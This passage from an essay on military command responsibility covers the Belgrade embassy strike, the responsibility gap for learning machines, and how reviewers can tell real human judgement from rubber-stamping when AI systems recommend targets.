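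A commander can fail the reasonable commander test without committing a crime. The NATO committee said that the crime of unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness, not simple negligence. An acquittal, or a decision not to prosecute, therefore doesn't show that a commander judged well.

### The wrong building in Belgrade

Anyone reviewing a strike needs to ask separately whether the outcome was bad, whether the decision was wrong on the evidence, and whether the commander is to blame. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 shows that the answers can differ.

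The outcome was plainly bad. The bombs killed three Chinese citizens in a building that was not a military target. American planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought military equipment.

Whether the decision was wrong on the evidence depends on whose decision it was. The senior leaders had a file identifying the building as the procurement agency, and the aircrew had no reason to doubt the target. The intelligence officer who located the building made an avoidable mistake by using a land-navigation method that gives only an approximate position. Reviewers then compared the coordinates with information that an analyst had already put in the database, a circular check that could not reveal the original error.

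The committee cleared the aircrew of blame and thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers.

The committee was probably right about criminal responsibility, but its reason doesn't settle whether the senior leaders deserved moral blame. The committee itself says that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence. Another intelligence officer suspected the mistake before the strike and tried to raise it, but the warning never reached managers who might have stopped the attack. If senior leaders knew that the checks were circular, or had provided no quick way to report a doubt, they would deserve some blame even though approving the file was reasonable. They would deserve much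 less if they had tested the system and found it reliable.

A commander can also decide wrongly and deserve little blame. Suppose an officer who has been awake for thirty hours misses a warning that a rested officer would have noticed. Her decision was wrong given the evidence she had, but whoever left her on duty may be more to blame than she is.

### Duties that remain after delegation

Commanders have to rely on other people's reports, but the judges in Rendulic's trial limited how far they can use those reports as an excuse. The United Nations War Crimes Commission records the judges' ruling that a commander cannot ordinarily deny knowing what is in reports sent to his headquarters. If a report is plainly incomplete, he has to ask for more information, and he can't use his own failure to ask as a defence.

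The judges were dealing with generals in occupied territory who claimed not to know about atrocities, not with commanders who had made honest mistakes about a target. The principle is still useful when a system produces the report. A commander should learn where the system was tested, how often it was wrong and whether its makers have changed it since. She should question recommendations that don't fit what she knows, and she must be able to stop using the system when it starts to fail.

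Suppose a program that identifies rocket launchers was tested in open desert, and the army uses it in a town. Investigators then find that three of the first twenty strikes hit delivery vans. The commander may already be at fault for using the program in a place so different from the test site. If she continues to order strikes on targets it identifies without finding out what went wrong, she is reckless.

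Software may also change what a reasonable commander ought to know. The Swedish Defence University's *Honest Errors?* (2021), a conference on the Rendulic case, asked what makes information reasonably available to a decision-maker, "human or otherwise". A program that can search every database in a headquarters makes more information available, so a commander who never searches with it may find it harder to plead ignorance.

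But an armed force can have information that the commander can't get. According to Bloomberg, the note about changes at the school in Minab was in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database. It would be unfair to blame the commander for missing a note she had no way to find, and fairer to ask who knew that the systems were unconnected and left them that way.

### The responsibility gap

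In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. We normally hold an operator responsible for a machine only if she can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it follows, so eventually neither its operator nor its manufacturer can predict its behaviour well enough to be responsible for it. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap.

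The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose badly, the commander did not make the choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

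The obvious reply is that the commander chose to use the machine. Kuennen (2023), in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, describes a workshop where cadets, philosophers and air force personnel discussed a case in which a target-identification tool contributed to civilian deaths. After they had debated for half an hour whether the analyst, the developers or others were responsible, a young officer answered, "The commander." Kuennen agrees. He says AI can spread responsibility across many people, but commanders have the final authority over its use and can reasonably be expected to take responsibility for the results.

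This reply is convincing when the commander accepts a known risk. If tests show that a system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and she plans to act on 500 of its recommendations, she should expect about ten errors. She can't claim afterwards that they came as a surprise, even though she couldn't predict which recommendations would be wrong.

Sparrow accepts that an officer is responsible for an artillery shell that misses its target, but thinks holding the officer responsible becomes unfair as a weapon makes more of its own choices. He has a point about blame. If the manufacturer changes the system overnight without telling anyone, and the error rate rises to 10 per cent, the extra errors are mainly the manufacturer's fault. The commander should still have to answer for the strikes by explaining what happened and making sure someone fixes the problem.

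People often take responsibility in this way without clearly being to blame. In 2009 Ray Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. His decision may well have been reasonable, although a reviewer would want to know whether the snipers and the gunners had misread the same movement. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting machines make such decisions.

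Even if everyone tests the system carefully and uses it within its limits, there will still be some deaths for which nobody is to blame. This also happens without AI, as when a bomb sets off explosives that nobody could have known about, and it would be unjust to blame someone anyway. Such deaths are more worrying if armed forces make them common by adopting systems they don't understand. In that case, the people who chose those systems are to blame for choosing them.

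Agents built on language models make it harder to tell an accident from a mistake. Davidovic points out that an agent's memory can lead it to treat two apparently identical situations differently. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether the agent made an error or had information the reviewer lacks. Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened. A commander who can explain why she used the agent, but not why it picked one truck over another, can answer only for the decision to use it.

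### Blame without power

Holding the commander responsible can also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely control fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the passengers, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it.

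An officer might have to review 300 recommended targets in a ten-hour shift, which gives her two minutes for each. She can't see the original images, and her superiors demand an explanation whenever she refuses a target but never when she approves one. If a strike then kills a family, the army can truthfully say that a person approved it, but the general who set the pace had limited how carefully she could check each target.

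The officer who approved the targets may still be partly to blame, because she could have reported that the job was impossible or refused to approve targets she couldn't assess. But her share of the blame should depend on what she knew and what she could realistically change. Saying that "the commander" is responsible is therefore too vague. Responsibility should also fall on whoever had the authority to slow the process down.

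### Ninety seconds to decide

A contributor to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a similar problem in a 2026 article. In the story, an ally's AI model recommends a strike to an Australian commander, with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have watched the target for sixteen hours. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer, and has to ask whether the Australian or the ally's standard applies. The commander authorises the strike, and it goes well.

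The contributor argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard applies when a system writes the recommendation. The Defence AI policy of March 2026 contains principles but no working procedure. The United States, Britain and NATO each describe human oversight differently, though the contributor says the reasonable commander test still applies under all three. Commanders therefore have a legal test, but no agreed account of what someone reasonable would do in those ninety seconds.

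The article proposes five draft procedures for units to try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
- Staff flag recommendations if the training data is suspect, an ally supplied it, or the model has recently changed.
- A second person must approve the riskier strikes.
- The legal officer asks five set questions.
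- The unit reviews AI-recommended strikes afterwards and keeps a record of the model and the checks.

The legal officer's questions are the most useful part. One is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. Asking this might have exposed the circular check in Belgrade. Another is what the commander would want to know if she had ten more seconds. If the answer is "who is in the building", she probably shouldn't authorise the strike. The spoken exchange is less useful, since repeating "0.94" shows only that she heard it. Even if the score is accurate, about six in a hundred such recommendations will be wrong, and the score doesn't measure whether the civilian harm would be excessive. The flag is also of limited use because it changes the paperwork and the later review but doesn't stop the strike.

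The commander can do much of the necessary work before the ninety seconds begin. The target in the story was one of seven on a list that staff had been working on since the previous shift. She could have used that time to question the ally's analysts, learn where the model tends to fail and decide what would make her refuse. The contributor ends by reminding readers that they can say no, but a commander who has never discussed when to refuse will find refusing much harder in ninety seconds.

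### Telling judgement from a formality

A reviewer can look for several signs that a commander really made the decision. Officers can fake all of them, especially once they know someone will check.

| Sign | How to fake it | A harder test |
|---|---|---|
| She spent time on the decision | Leave the file open while doing something else | Did she look at the images or question anyone? |
| She considered alternatives | Have staff add options that nobody would choose | Was any rejected option practical and less harmful? |
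| She has refused some recommendations | Reject a few unimportant targets | Do her refusals match errors that other people find? |
| She gave reasons before the strike | Paste in a standard paragraph or have software write one | Do the reasons mention facts specific to this target? |
| She can explain the forecast | Memorise the score and some technical terms | Can she say which assumption matters most, and what would follow if it were wrong? |

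A commander who has studied a target all day may need only a minute to make a careful decision about it. The quick approvals that +972 reported for Lavender are more troubling, because the officers apparently checked little beyond the target's sex.

Refusals are most informative over many cases. Suppose a system was wrong 5 per cent of the time in tests, and an officer who reviews its recommendations properly would catch half the errors. In 400 recommendations, she should refuse about ten. If she has refused none, either the system is much more accurate than it was in tests or she isn't really checking. But if headquarters demanded ten refusals, officers would probably refuse ten recommendations regardless of the quality of the targets.

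A commander's reasons count for more if she recorded them before the strike, since even honest people tend to reconstruct their reasoning once they know the result. Knowing the result can also distort the reviewer's judgement. One precaution is to give the original file to several experienced officers without telling them how the strike ended, along with files on strikes that went well. If most of them would have refused the strike, the commander probably decided badly. If most would have approved it, her decision was at least normal for her profession. But officers who all trust the same software may approve the same bad target, so the reviewer also has to ask whether the normal practice was reasonable.
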